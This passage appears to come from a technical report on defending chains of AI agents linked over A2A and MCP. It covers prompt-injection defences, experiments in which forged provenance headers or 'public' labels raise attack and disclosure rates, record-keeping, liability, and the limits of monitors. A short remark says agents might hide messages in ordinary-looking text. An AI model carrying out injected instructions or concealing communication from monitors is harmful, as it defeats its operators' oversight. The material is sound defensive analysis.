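CaMeL's tags are one example of information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data and uses the labels to block certain actions. *CARI* (2026) lists two other systems of this kind for agents, FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity. The basic rule is that whatever an agent produces inherits the sources of everything that went into it. If *S*(*x*) is the set of sources of *x*, and a model writes *y* after reading *x*₁ to *xₙ*, then

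*S*(*y*) = *S*(*x*₁) ∪ *S*(*x*₂) ∪ … ∪ *S*(*xₙ*).

If B's model reads A's request and C's room description, the itinerary it writes is labelled with the sources {A, C}. A policy might forbid B to take a payment address from anything whose sources include C. Paraphrasing doesn't remove the label, because the label depends only on what the model read. *Sleeper Channels and Provenance Gates* (2026) extends the rule to an agent's memory, files and tool calls, so a note from C would keep its label even if B used it weeks later. The paper proposes a design but reports no measurements.

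*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves for a small formal language that changing untrusted data can't affect any value that passes a test for trust. Real software can fall short of this, as CaMeL does. If a program sets a flag only when C's price is low, the flag reveals something about the price, but CaMeL may still treat the flag as trusted. The LLMbda paper identified this gap, and Peters-Gill and colleagues have since acknowledged it.

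The main practical difficulty is that labels accumulate. After B's model has compared ten hotels, everything it writes is labeled with all ten names, and a strict policy would block most of what it tries to do. Fixed fields can help avoid this. Once B's code has checked that a price is a number between 1 and 1,000, it can safely use the price in a comparison where room descriptions are not allowed.

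### Limiting the damage

The remaining defences apply after a model has been fooled. IsolateGPT, also listed in *CARI*, runs each untrusted extension in a separate context. Progent lets developers write rules for which tools an agent may use and with what arguments. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) tested Progent on an agent. Without protection, 58% of attacks succeeded in a workplace chat application and 19% in banking. With Progent, the average success rate across all applications was 4.2% for standard attacks and 2.6% for attacks designed to get around it. The paper warns that its adaptive attack was weak and that it tested only one model, so the low figure may overstate Progent's effectiveness.

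Ordinary restrictions in an agent's software also stop some attacks. *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026) reports 1,200 attacks over A2A on three agent programs, combined with five Chinese models. The attacker asked each agent to install a tool that would send out a decoy secret file. The models refused in 609 runs. In the other 591, restrictions on tools, files or network access blocked the attack 234 times (about 40%), and the attacker got the file 340 times.

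Willison's "lethal trifecta" helps identify which restrictions matter most. An agent can leak secrets if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent that uses A2A to deal with strangers always has the last two, so its operator can reduce the risk mainly by limiting the private data it can access. For example, B doesn't need the employee's passport number while comparing hotels.

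When an action can't be undone, the last defence is to have a person approve it. In *Proposal for Improving Google A2A Protocol*, Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025) suggest adding a consent field to A2A messages that states which data an agent wants to share, for what purpose and with whom. In their example, the customer approves the hotel, flight and taxi together. The bank then issues a payment token valid for five minutes and asks the customer to confirm by text message or fingerprint. Since the bank contacts the customer directly, a compromised agent can't fake the confirmation. The agent could still influence the description of what the customer is approving, so ordinary code should write that description from the actual payment data. Approval also does little to stop injected instructions from spreading, because nobody would think to require approval for passing on a paragraph of text.

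### What a protocol could carry

B can use all of these defences on its own, but a protocol could strengthen some of them.

| Defence | What B can do alone | What a protocol could add |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | Reject replies in any other format | Shared forms for common jobs |
| Classifier | Scan incoming messages | Very little |
| Model training | Choose a resistant model | Nothing |
| Separate planner | Keep replies away from the planner | Separate places for instructions and data |
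| Information-flow labels | Track sources inside its own system | The sources of each part of a message |
| Restrictions and approval | Limit its tools, ask its own staff | Narrow credentials, a standard consent request |

Labels are the most frequently proposed measure and the easiest to get wrong, because a label might be an input to program code or just text for a model to read. Han tested labels meant for a model to read. The strong version described the message as untrusted and sent by another agent, while the weak version mentioned only that it had arrived over A2A. The table shows the share of attacks in which the model carried out at least part of the attacker's request. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, was run here with the Chinese models.

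| Agent program | No label | Weak label | Strong label | Strong label, forged header |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 84% | 69% | 28% | 23% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 42% | 13% | 52% |

The strong label helped a lot until the attacker added one line claiming that the message came directly from the local user. That line removed most of the benefit in Claude Code but made no clear difference in OpenClaw. Han's explanation is that a claim about where a message came from is part of the message and doesn't prove anything. The agents' memories had an even larger effect. In a smaller experiment, a stored record that a similar request had succeeded raised the breach rate from 40% to 81%, and a record that one had failed lowered the rate to 6%.

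Labels that mark a record as public or confidential can also backfire. *Public-Sharing Labels and Verbatim Field Egress in an MCP-to-A2A Agent Configuration* (Mahapatra, 2026) describes an experiment in which models read fictional customer records over MCP and decided whether to pass anything to a remote agent over A2A. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed details in 5 of 40 trials when the record had no label and in 37 of 40 when its first line said that it was public and could be shared. GPT-5.6 Luna's count rose from 0 to 10, and GPT-5.6 Terra's stayed at 0. The effect of a "confidential" label was unclear because the models disclosed so little without one. Sonnet 5 was arguably right to believe the label, but anyone who can edit a record's first line may be able to get a model to disclose the rest.

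The receiver's software can prevent simple forgeries by writing the label itself. B's software identifies the sender from the web connection rather than from the message's contents, as Red Hat (2025) explains. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare system that adds the sender's identity in this way and tells the model to trust no other claim about who sent the message. But B's software can record only that the message came from C, so it relies on C to disclose any text copied from elsewhere.

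Two proposals try to carry that information further. *HDP* (2026) would attach a signed record of the human's original delegation. This helps establish responsibility but, by the paper's own account, doesn't prevent injection. Developers at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed trust and sensitivity annotations for MCP (SEP-1913). These would mark tool results as sensitive or as coming from outside, and a session's sensitivity level could rise but never fall. It was one of five open ideas for new annotations in March 2026, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). A group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Anthropic, among others, is considering all five, but it can only make recommendations.

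### Whose problem is injection?

Many people who work on the protocols think that injection is a problem for applications. A2A delivers text without interpreting it, much as HTTP delivers web pages, and nobody blames HTTP when a page contains a scam. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* attributes A2A's risks to how people implement and use it. MCP's developers had much the same argument over its existing annotations, which let a server label a tool as read-only, for example. Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use such a label if it might be false. Another reviewer wanted clients to ignore all annotations from untrusted servers. The developers compromised by calling the annotations hints. The MCP project now argues that a mechanism such as a sandbox should enforce anything that must be true, because a dishonest server can supply false annotations.

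The case for shared rules is that the least careful agent exposes the others. B may handle hotel listings badly, and A then receives the result from a partner it has good reason to trust. The work on CaMeL strengthens this case by showing that even careful agents can fail together if the connection between them loses track of where text came from. Peters-Gill and colleagues conclude that information should never become more trusted just by crossing from one agent to another, which no agent can guarantee alone.

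The comparison with HTTP supports both sides. HTTP doesn't check whether web pages are safe, but it does carry security rules for browsers. A site can use the Content-Security-Policy header to specify which scripts the browser may run, and the browser blocks the rest. This works because browsers can distinguish scripts from text and because a few companies make nearly all browsers. Language models can't reliably distinguish instructions from data, so the software around them would have to enforce any label the protocol carried.

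It seems reasonable for a protocol to carry labels that can only reduce trust, unless they are signed by a source the receiver already knows. Text without a label would count as untrusted, so an attacker would gain nothing by removing one. An honest travel agency could mark the part of an itinerary that came from a hotel, and the firm could believe the mark because the agency has little reason to make its own message look worse. MCP's current annotations follow a similar principle, since a tool without any counts as potentially destructive, though clients vary in how strictly they apply this. Labels would not stop a dishonest agency, but they would help honest ones avoid passing on other people's instructions by accident, which is how most of the propagation in the experiments happened.

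### A plan for the conference trip

The firm and the travel agency could combine these defences as follows:

1. A's planner works only from the employee's request. Information from the conference website reaches B as dates and an address in fixed fields.
2. B asks hotels for quotations on the short form, with one more field for free cancellation. Hotels' descriptions go to the employee as plain text, after a classifier has scanned them, and no model with tools reads them.
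3. B labels every value from C and uses it only for bookings at C. It keeps a separate memory for each customer and saves only checked fields.
4. A treats B's itinerary as data. Ordinary code copies the dates and addresses into the calendar.
5. The employee approves any purchase that can't be refunded, on a page that the firm's own code fills in. Refundable rooms under €480 go through automatically.

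The employee loses some convenience because B can no longer assess descriptions of quiet rooms, and both companies must write more software. In return, a sentence planted in C's listing cannot reach a model that could act on it or pass it to A.

C can still send false information. Suppose it offers a double room for €465 and sets the free cancellation field to "true" when the room is non-refundable. The message contains no instruction, its label is correct and every value is in range, so B's program treats the room as refundable and books it without asking anyone. The firm finds out when the employee's plans change and the hotel keeps the money. To get it back, the firm will have to prove what C's quotation said.

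## Keeping records of a chain and deciding who is responsible

The refund dispute is fairly simple because it depends on one field in one message, but most disputes would be messier. Suppose the employee asks for a quiet double room in Lisbon from 8 to 11 March, and the confirmation is for a non-refundable suite at €1,140, although the hotel had double rooms for €465. Agent B had passed on its own spending limit of €1,500 instead of a lower one, so the payment service accepted Agent C's charge. The hotel refuses a refund, and the firm wants to know who owes it the extra €675.

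The employee may have been vague, or A may have reworded the request badly. B may favour suites because the agency earns a commission on them, or a hidden instruction in the hotel's listing may have steered B's model. To determine what happened, an investigator needs records that belong to different organisations.

| What the investigator must establish | Record | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| What the employee asked for and approved | The conversation with A, the approval screen | The firm |
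| What A asked B to do | The A2A messages between them | The firm and the agency |
| What B asked for and what C offered | The A2A messages between them | The agency and the hotel |
| Why B accepted the suite | B's prompts, tool results and model version | The agency |
| Why C chose a suite | C's prompts, prices and free rooms | The hotel |
| Whose authority covered the charge | The credential and the payment log | The payment service |

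The firm has its own copy of only the first two records. The others may not exist, because both protocols leave record-keeping largely to developers. Even a complete list of MCP tool calls may not show whose request caused them, since linking a session to an identity was also optional when the NSA examined the protocol.

### One identifier for the whole job

Software companies already use a method called distributed tracing to follow one request through many machines. The first program creates a random identifier for the request, and every later program passes it on and attaches it to its own records. In the most widely used format, the W3C Trace Context standard, a field called `traceparent` holds the 32-character trace identifier, a 16-character identifier for the sender's own entry, and a flag that shows whether the sender is recording the trace. The receiver keeps the trace identifier,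 creates a new identifier for its own entry, and records the sender's entry as the parent.

MCP's July 2026 revision documents where this field and two others go in a request. Of those two, one holds data for particular monitoring products, and the other, `baggage`, holds any values the sender wants to pass to later programs. According to Model Context Protocol, standardizing the names lets one trace continue from the application that hosts an agent to an MCP server and the services behind it. Kearns (2026), in *MCP in production*, contrasts this single trace with "disconnected log lines in four places". A2A messages travel as ordinary web requests, which can carry the same fields in their headers.

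If all three organisations pass the identifier on, their combined records of the booking might look like this, with the identifiers shortened:

| Recorded by | Trace | Entry | Parent | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 4bf9 | a1 | none | The employee asks A to arrange the trip |
| Firm | 4bf9 | a2 | a1 | A sends the job to B |
| Agency | 4bf9 | b1 | a2 | B asks C for a room |
| Hotel | 4bf9 | c1 | b1 | C books a suite and charges €1,140 |

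The investigator can start from the charge and follow each entry's parent back to the employee. But nobody signs these entries, so the agency could delete b1, change its time or attach another customer's trace identifier to it. The agency could also start a new trace before contacting the hotel, which the standard allows, perhaps just to keep its client list private. If the agents used a token that lists the agents in the chain, it would still connect the two traces.

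Many companies also keep only a sample of their traces to save money. If each of the three independently kept a random 10%, the chance that all three kept the records of this booking would be 1 in 1,000. The flag lets them all keep or discard the same traces, but a receiver doesn't have to follow it.

Even a perfect trace records calls but not the reasons for them. Kearns describes an automated GitHub job that only had to scan local files but called a tool for searching repositories 342 times in one run, 58% of all its tool calls. The log showed that the tool was unnecessary, and the fix was to remove it, but nothing in the log explained why the model kept calling it. In the case of the suite, the reason is what the parties dispute. B's written reasoning might help if the agency kept it and agreed to share it, although a model's explanation can leave out what influenced its choice.

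### Receipts and logs that reveal tampering

A signed receipt protects a record from a party that wants to change it. When C makes an offer, it signs the text, the time and the trace identifier. B likewise signs its acceptance, and each keeps the other's signature. The hotel can't later claim it offered a double, and the agency can't deny accepting the suite. In 2024 the IETF published a standard for signing web requests and responses, but neither A2A nor MCP requires agents to use it.

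Receipts cover only what passes between two parties. For events inside one organisation, such as B's search of its hotel database, a hash-linked log makes later changes detectable, using the same kind of fingerprints as Certificate Transparency. If *e*ₙ is the newest entry in the log and *H* is the hash function that computes the fingerprints, the log stores

*h*ₙ = *H*(*h*ₙ₋₁, *e*ₙ).

Each fingerprint therefore depends on all earlier entries. If someone at the agency changes entry 40 of 100, fingerprints 40 to 100 no longer match.

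The agency could recalculate those 61 fingerprints, so the method works only if an outsider has a copy of a recent one. If the agency sends its latest fingerprint to an independent service every hour, it has at most an hour to rewrite an entry unnoticed. Linking also can't reveal an event that the agency never entered, though a receipt sometimes can. If the hotel holds B's signed acceptance but B's log has no such message, the log is incomplete.

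Keeping these records creates privacy risks. Complete logs of the trip would include the employee's dates, hotel preferences and perhaps passport number, and every copy is another target for thieves. A careless developer might also put a customer's name in the `baggage` field and so send it to every company down the chain. European data protection law requires companies to delete personal data they no longer need, which is difficult in a log that nobody can alter.

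The usual compromise is to keep the text in ordinary storage, where the company can delete it later, and put only its fingerprint in the linked log. But a predictable text is easy to recover from its fingerprint. If the text is only a whole-euro price from €1 to €1,000, anyone can calculate all 1,000 possible fingerprints and see which one matches. Adding a long random value to the text before calculating the fingerprint prevents this.

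Deleting logs early protects privacy but can destroy evidence. If B books the room on 5 December, the employee might first notice the problem at check-in on 8 March, 93 days later. An agency that deletes its logs after 30 days would no longer have the logs of the booking.

### How often investigators find the cause

Suppose the investigator obtains every record and all of them are genuine. Finding the cause is still hard, even in systems where one developer owns all the agents. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems in a dataset called Who&When. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive error in each. They defined a decisive error with a thought experiment:

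1. Take a failed run and replace one mistaken step with a correct one.
2. Leave the earlier steps as they were and let the later ones adjust.
3. If the run would now succeed, the mistake was decisive. If several mistakes qualify, choose the earliest.

Labeling the logs took the experts about 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o. It named the agent most accurately when it read the whole log at once (53.5% correct) and the step most accurately when it read one step at a time (14.2%). Random guessing would have found the step about 11.6% of the time. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, step accuracy fell to nearly zero. The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many cases. In the one system with enough cases to count, every method identified the agent that made the most decisive errors. An agency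 could use them to find its weakest component, but not to settle a dispute about one booking.

Part of the problem was missing information, because Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that at least 21% of its cases can't be reliably attributed for this reason. They recorded 220 new failures along with every agent's inputs and configuration. Their best method for reading logs identified the right agent 65.9% of the time and the right step 30.3% of the time. Without the inputs and configuration, those figures fell to 54% and 17%. With them, rerunning the system from the suspicious steps raised step accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3%. All these results are for an investigating model that had the correct answer to the original task. Under opaque execution, the employee's firm is in the weaker position,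 because it sees what B wrote but not what B read.

Because an error may become visible only many steps later, two papers improved on earlier methods by tracing how later steps used information from earlier ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) raised step accuracy on the two parts of Who&When by 3.45 and 4.40 percentage points over the previous best. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one agent retrieved a correct table of films, another overlooked a film in it, and the final answer was five instead of six. The method correctly identified the second agent as the source of the error. At best, it found the right agent in 72.3% of Who&When cases and the right step in 52.7%. Its diagnoses also helped agents do better on later tasks.

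Scores are higher still on a newer dataset, Who&When Pro. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the dataset's makers inserted an error into successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed, so they know the cause of each failure. On 300 of these runs, the method of Deng and colleagues found the right step 80.3% of the time. But inserted errors seem to be much easier to find. When the same model was just given the whole log, it found the right step 69.7% of the time on those runs, compared with 17.9% on Who&When.

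*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) offers a partial explanation. In two of the agent systems in Who&When Pro, a simple word-based classifier found 95% to 100% of the errors by reading each step's reasoning on its own. It couldn't compare a step with the rest of the run, so it must have recognised the errors by their wording. On another dataset, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. A high score on inserted errors is therefore weak evidence that a method could explain a real failure.

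Experts also disagree about what counts as the cause. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which three experts marked every faulty step in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. For example, one expert expected an agent to search the web first, while another thought it reasonable to start by writing code. The researchers argue that models are better at finding faulty steps than earlier tests suggested, because those tests accepted only one answer. That is a fair defence of the models, but a court still has to decide who is liable when experts disagree about the cause.

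The suite raises the same difficulty. Suppose the records show that A left the word "double" out of its request, B passed on too high a limit, and C chose its quietest room, which was a suite. Correcting any one of these mistakes would have prevented the loss. Zhang and colleagues' rule blames A because it acted first. Chen and colleagues' rule blames an agent that was supposed to catch an earlier error and didn't, which could be B. Logs can't settle which rule is right, because that depends on what each party owed the others. Also, in the systems these studies examined, no agent had an owner with a reason to falsify the records.

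### What a signed mandate proves

It is easier to establish what the employee agreed to buy. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced in September 2025, records the user's consent in signed documents called mandates. Its first version, which Huang and Huang (2025), in *Secure Use of the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, analysed, had separate mandates for the user's intent, the shopping cart and the payment. The current specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, has a checkout mandate for the purchase and a payment mandate for the money. When the user is present, a purchase works as follows:

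1. The hotel signs a description of the room, the dates, the price and the terms.
2. The agent doing the shopping prepares both mandates from this description.
3. A "trusted surface", a screen controlled by ordinary code with no language model involved, shows the purchase to the employee, who signs.
4. The hotel and the payment companies check the signatures and confirm that both mandates refer to the same signed description.
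5. They return signed receipts that record whether they accepted the mandates.

In UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, the signature on the buyer's side also covers the hotel's signature, which ties both sides to the same terms. If the employee had signed for a double room and the hotel had charged for a suite, these documents would prove the mismatch.

An employee who doesn't want to approve each purchase can sign an "open" mandate in advance, which sets limits and names the key of the agent that may use it. The agent later signs a "closed" mandate for a particular room, and the hotel must check that the room is within every limit. If the employee signed for any room in Lisbon on those dates up to €1,500, the suite qualifies, and the mandate is evidence against the firm. If the limits had included free cancellation in a form the hotel's software could check, the hotel would have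 had to reject the purchase.

A mandate proves that someone with the right key approved certain terms. It doesn't prove that the employee read them or that they match the original request. The shopping agent writes the limits, so if it misunderstood the employee or obeyed an injected instruction, it could ask for a signature on the wrong ones. The signature also doesn't have to be the employee's. AP2 allows hotels and payment companies to trust mandates from an approved agent provider, and the record then shows only that the provider vouched for the user's consent.

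Version 0.2 doesn't cover how one shopping agent delegates a mandate to another, which A would need to do when it hands the job to B. It also sets no rules for how long companies must keep mandates, how others can obtain them or how to resolve a dispute. Under the specification, the checkout mandate should come from the shopping agent or the merchant. If B does the shopping, the firm has to ask the agency or the hotel for the document that might prove them wrong, so it should require a copy at the time of purchase.

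### What current law expects of each party

No major body of law treats a chain of agents as a unit. Each party has its own duties, which depend on what it does and whom it deals with.

| Party | What it controls | Main source of legal duties |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | The request and any approvals | The employment contract |
| Employee's firm, which deploys A | A's instructions, tools and spending limits | Contracts made through A; the AI Act if the use is high-risk |
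| Model developer | The model's behaviour and documentation | The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models; product liability |
| Agency and hotel, which operate B and C | Their agents and their choice of partners | Contracts with customers; the AI Act if the use is high-risk |
| Registry | Which agents it lists | Its terms of service; general rules for online platforms |

The EU's AI Act has the most specific rules on records. High-risk systems must log events automatically and allow people to oversee them and intervene. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months. Most of these duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, which Cooley dates to 27 July that year, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in fields such as employment, education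 and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists the changes that took effect on 2 December 2026, which concern new prohibitions and the marking of AI-generated content.

Hotel bookings aren't a high-risk use, so the act's logging rules won't apply to this trip even in 2028. They would apply to agents that screen job applicants, but a firm would have to keep only the logs under its own control, not those of agents further down the chain. The act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs from them. This is practical with a long-term supplier, but difficult when hiring an unfamiliar agent from a registry within seconds.

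The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It explicitly counts software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were careless. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. This helps people who can't inspect how an agent works, but a company can disclose only the logs it has. The directive also wouldn't help with the suite, because it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, and the firm is a company that has lost only money.

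The remaining option is contract law, where courts generally treat what software does as the act of whoever uses it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and ordered the airline to compensate a customer the chatbot had misinformed. Singapore's highest court decided a closer case in 2020, after a technical fault led automated programs to trade cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The court looked at what the programmer knew and intended, and on that basis held that the exchange had no right to reverse the trades. That test is hard to apply to Agent C because nobody at the hotel wrote a rule about when to choose a suite.

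A model law that a United Nations commission adopted in 2024 would give the firm a better argument. It attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses the system, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. But it also offers countries a rule that stops a party from relying on an action if that party should have known the other side couldn't reasonably have expected it. The hotel might lose under this rule if B's message had asked for a double. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

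Under agency law, an agent is a person or company that acts for another, so the travel agency is the firm's agent but B is only the agency's tool. The firm is bound by a booking if it authorised the agency to make it, or if it gave the hotel good reason to think it had. A €480 limit on the credential would have shown the hotel that a €1,140 suite was beyond the agency's authority. The actual limit of €1,500 suggested that the suite was allowed, so the firm's best claim is probably against the agency, which should have lowered the limit.

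### Knowing which agent acted

For any of these claims to succeed, the firm must know whom to pursue. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving an identifier to each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. This would work like an aircraft's registration number, which identifies one plane and leads to information about all planes of that type. Others could use an agent's identifier to look up its safety certificates, its past incidents and whom to contact if it malfunctions. An agent card identifies B as a service rather than a particular instance, but the agency may run thousands of copies of B and may have changed the model since the booking.

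Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most useful for agents that make payments or contact people, and suggest that the services those agents depend on could encourage the use of identifiers. For example, a hotel could refuse bookings from agents without one. The identifier would need a reliable link to a person or company, because an agent can't pay compensation, but the link doesn't have to be visible to everyone. The hotel might see only a number that a court could later connect to the user's firm. Hotels could track customers whose identifiers stayed the same across bookings, so a new identifier for each job would be safer.

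In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an initiative on standards for AI agents, which covers open protocols as well as research on security and identity. The same month, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper proposing to demonstrate how companies could use existing standards such as OAuth to identify their agents and control their access. The centre also asked how to make agents' logs tamper-proof and how to tie each action back to the human who authorised it. NIST's standards are voluntary, but companies could write them into contracts, and courts could then use them to judge whether an operator had been careless.

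### One answerable party or several

Some of these problems disappear if the law makes the first deployer (the company that gives the user an agent) responsible for the whole chain. The user would need to prove only what they asked for and what they got. The deployer chose the other agents, or at least the rules for choosing them, and can buy insurance. It would also have a reason to avoid partners who keep poor records.

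EU law already works this way for package holidays. A company that sells a flight and a hotel as a package is responsible to the traveller for both, even if other companies provide them, and can then try to recover its costs from the supplier at fault. The rule doesn't cover business trips booked under a general agreement, so the employee's firm probably couldn't use it.

The main objection is that the first deployer may pay for mistakes it could neither see nor prevent. A start-up whose assistant finds agents on the open web would face claims over hotels it had never heard of. It might then use only a few large partners, which would defeat much of the purpose of an open protocol. A careless hotel would also have little reason to improve if nobody could trace a loss back to it.

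Dividing liability according to control seems fairer. A court might decide that the hotel was 60% responsible for the €675, the agency 30% and the firm 10%, so the hotel would pay €405 and the agency €202.50. But to set these shares, the court would need the records of all three and a way to weigh their mistakes. In the study by In and colleagues, each expert took about 31 minutes to examine a run with an average of 33 steps. At €150 an hour, three experts would cost about €233, or a third of the loss, and they might still disagree.

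The two approaches can work together. The first deployer could compensate the user promptly and then recover money from the others according to how much control each had. Any party that failed to produce its records would be presumed to be at fault. This rule would give companies a reason to keep good logs, but it would also encourage them to keep too much personal data, so the law would have to specify which records to keep and when to delete them.

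The firm doesn't have to wait for such a law. Its contract with the travel agency could require B to obtain a signed quotation for every room, send the firm a copy at once and keep the original until six months after the trip. The contract could also require the agency to refund the difference if it can't produce the quotation. For the suite, the agency would then either pay the €675 or give the firm the quotation it needs for a claim against the hotel.

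## Monitoring messages between agents

A signed quotation helps the firm get its money back, but only after the hotel has charged it. A monitor, software that examines agents' messages and actions during a job, might block the charge or at least warn the firm before the employee travels. Where the monitor runs mostly determines what it can detect, and whether anyone can act on its warnings depends on how rare attacks are.

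### Where a monitor can run

Encryption stops outsiders on the network from reading agents' messages. Opaque execution hides each agent's reasoning and tools from its partners, and ownership keeps each organisation's records from everyone else. A monitor of the conference trip would meet these obstacles in different places:

| Position of the monitor | What it can read | What it can't read, and why |
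|---|---|---|
| Beside Agent A | The employee's request, A's prompts and written reasoning, its tool calls, its messages to and from B | B's reasoning and tools (opaque execution); B's messages to C (ownership) |
| The firm's gateway | Messages between A and B; A's calls to outside MCP servers | A's reasoning, unless A's software reports it; B's messages to C (ownership) |
| The network between the firm and the agency | Addresses, times and sizes of messages | Their contents (encryption) |
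| A registry | Searches for travel agents; agent cards and changes to them | Whether A hired B, and everything they wrote (ownership) |
| The firm, agency and hotel together | All messages on both A2A hops | Any reasoning the three don't share (opaque execution) |

Placing a monitor beside an agent gives the most detail. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) calls such a monitor a sidecar, a separate program on the agent's machine that checks everything the agent sends or receives. It could remove the employee's passport number from a message before A sends it. However, an intruder who controls the machine may also control the monitor. *TLS 1.3 Impact to Enterprise Security* (Banghart, 2021) lists this as one weakness of monitoring at endpoints, the machines at either end of a connection, because a compromised machine can disguise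 its behaviour.

A gateway runs on a different machine, so a compromised Agent A can't switch it off, but it has to be the only way out of the firm's network. The NSA recommends an outgoing proxy that allows connections only to listed addresses, but warns that proxies able to interpret MCP are still immature and should be used cautiously with sensitive data. Kale adds that the end of MCP sessions makes monitoring harder, since the gateway now has to check every call instead of just the start of a session. Some attacks also begin where no gateway can observe them. For example, an MCP server can now send a small web page for the user's application to display, and a malicious script in that page would run inside the application.

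A registry's operator learns that someone at the firm searched for a travel agency, but doesn't learn about the booking. The operator can also notice if an agency's card suddenly lists new skills. If the firm has entered B's address in A's settings, the operator learns nothing.

Nobody has the combined view in the last row of the table, although it would be the most useful. Gosmar and Dahl describe a passive listener that receives a copy of every message, but their agents all publish to one shared conversation. A2A messages go directly from one agent to the next, so all three organisations would have to send copies to a common monitor, and the hotel would have to trust that monitor with its prices. A cloud company that hosted all three agents might have technical access to the whole chain, but probably no right to use it. Outsiders can do little more than count the services they can reach.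 A scan by the company Censys, which Kale cites, found 12,520 MCP services exposed to the public Internet in April 2026, but a scan can't show what agents use them for.

### What a standard format makes visible

A2A defines the same set of states for every task, so a single rule can cover all the firm's partners. The firm might want an alert when a remote agent asks for authorisation twice in one task, or when more than a fifth of an agency's tasks fail in a day. The NSA suggests similar signals for MCP, such as malformed requests, repeated requests and failed permission checks. A program can count all of these without interpreting the text.

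The headers that MCP's July 2026 revision added go further, because they name the operation. If the hotel offered its booking system as an MCP server, a request to book a room would carry three of them:

| Header | Value in this request | What a gateway learns |
|---|---|---|
| `Mcp-Name` | `book_room` | Which tool the client wants to use |
| `Mcp-Method` | `tools/call` | That the client is calling a tool, not just listing what is on offer |
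| `MCP-Protocol-Version` | `2026-07-28` | Which edition of the rules applies |

Kearns explains that the version and the method are required on every such request. The name is also required when a client calls a tool, reads a resource or fetches a prompt template. A gateway can therefore let agents search for rooms freely, limit them to five bookings an hour and refuse cancellations without reading the request body.

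The Model Context Protocol project requires servers to reject requests whose headers don't match the body, but this only partly resolves Akamai's concern about such mismatches. The rule protects servers that follow it, but not a firm whose agent could be sending data to a server that ignores the mismatch. To guard against leaks, a gateway has to read the body and compare it with the headers itself.

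The headers also travel inside the encrypted connection, so the gateway has to decrypt the traffic even if it doesn't read the body. The connection must therefore end at the gateway, with a second connection from there to the server. The tool name in the header also gives little information, since the header would be identical for a €465 double room and a €1,140 suite.

A2A messages don't name an action. If B writes to C that the guest "would appreciate something more spacious", a monitor can see from the format who wrote the message, when, and for which task. The monitor has to interpret whether the message reflects the employee's wish, the agency's hope for a commission, or an injected instruction. B's reasoning might settle this, but the hotel and the firm don't have access to it.

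Harm can also arise from steps that are each acceptable. Suppose B books four refundable rooms for the same nights, each below the firm's €480 approval limit, and then fails to cancel three. Every message passes inspection, but the firm owes up to €1,920. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove that if each part of an attack looks like ordinary traffic, no monitor, however capable, can reliably catch the attack by judging the parts separately. Agents might also hide messages to one another in ordinary-looking text, so even a monitor that reads every word could miss some of what they communicate.

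### A thousand false alarms a day

Suppose a large company's agents exchange 1,000,000 messages a day, of which 10 are malicious. Its monitor catches 95% of malicious messages and wrongly flags only 0.1% of harmless ones, which would be an excellent result. On an average day:

- it catches 0.95 × 10 = 9.5 malicious messages;
- it wrongly flags 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000 harmless ones;
- the share of its alerts that are real is 9.5 / 1,009.5 ≈ 0.9%.

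If a person needs five minutes to review each alert, the company needs 84 hours of review a day, which is full-time work for between ten and eleven people. About one in every 106 alerts would be a real attack, and reviewers would find it hard to stay attentive.

Catching more attacks barely changes this. A monitor that caught all 10 would still have about 99% false alarms. Cutting the rate of wrong flags by a factor of ten, to 0.01%, would raise the share of real alerts to about 9%. The company can also change what the monitor examines:

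| What the monitor examines | Alerts a day | Real alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every message | 1,010 | 9.5 | 0.9% |
| Each chain as a whole | 30 | 9.5 | 32% |
| Only messages about risky actions | 28 | 7.6 | 28% |

The second row assumes that the messages belong to 20,000 chains of 50 messages each, that each malicious message is in a different chain, and that the monitor is as accurate about chains as it was about messages. The last assumption is doubtful. If the company flags every chain that contains a flagged message, each harmless chain has 50 chances of a false alarm, and about 4.9% of them (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) will have one. That makes about 975 false alarms, only slightly fewer than before. Scoring chains helps only if the monitor reads each chain as a unit and uses the surrounding messages to dismiss a suspicious one.

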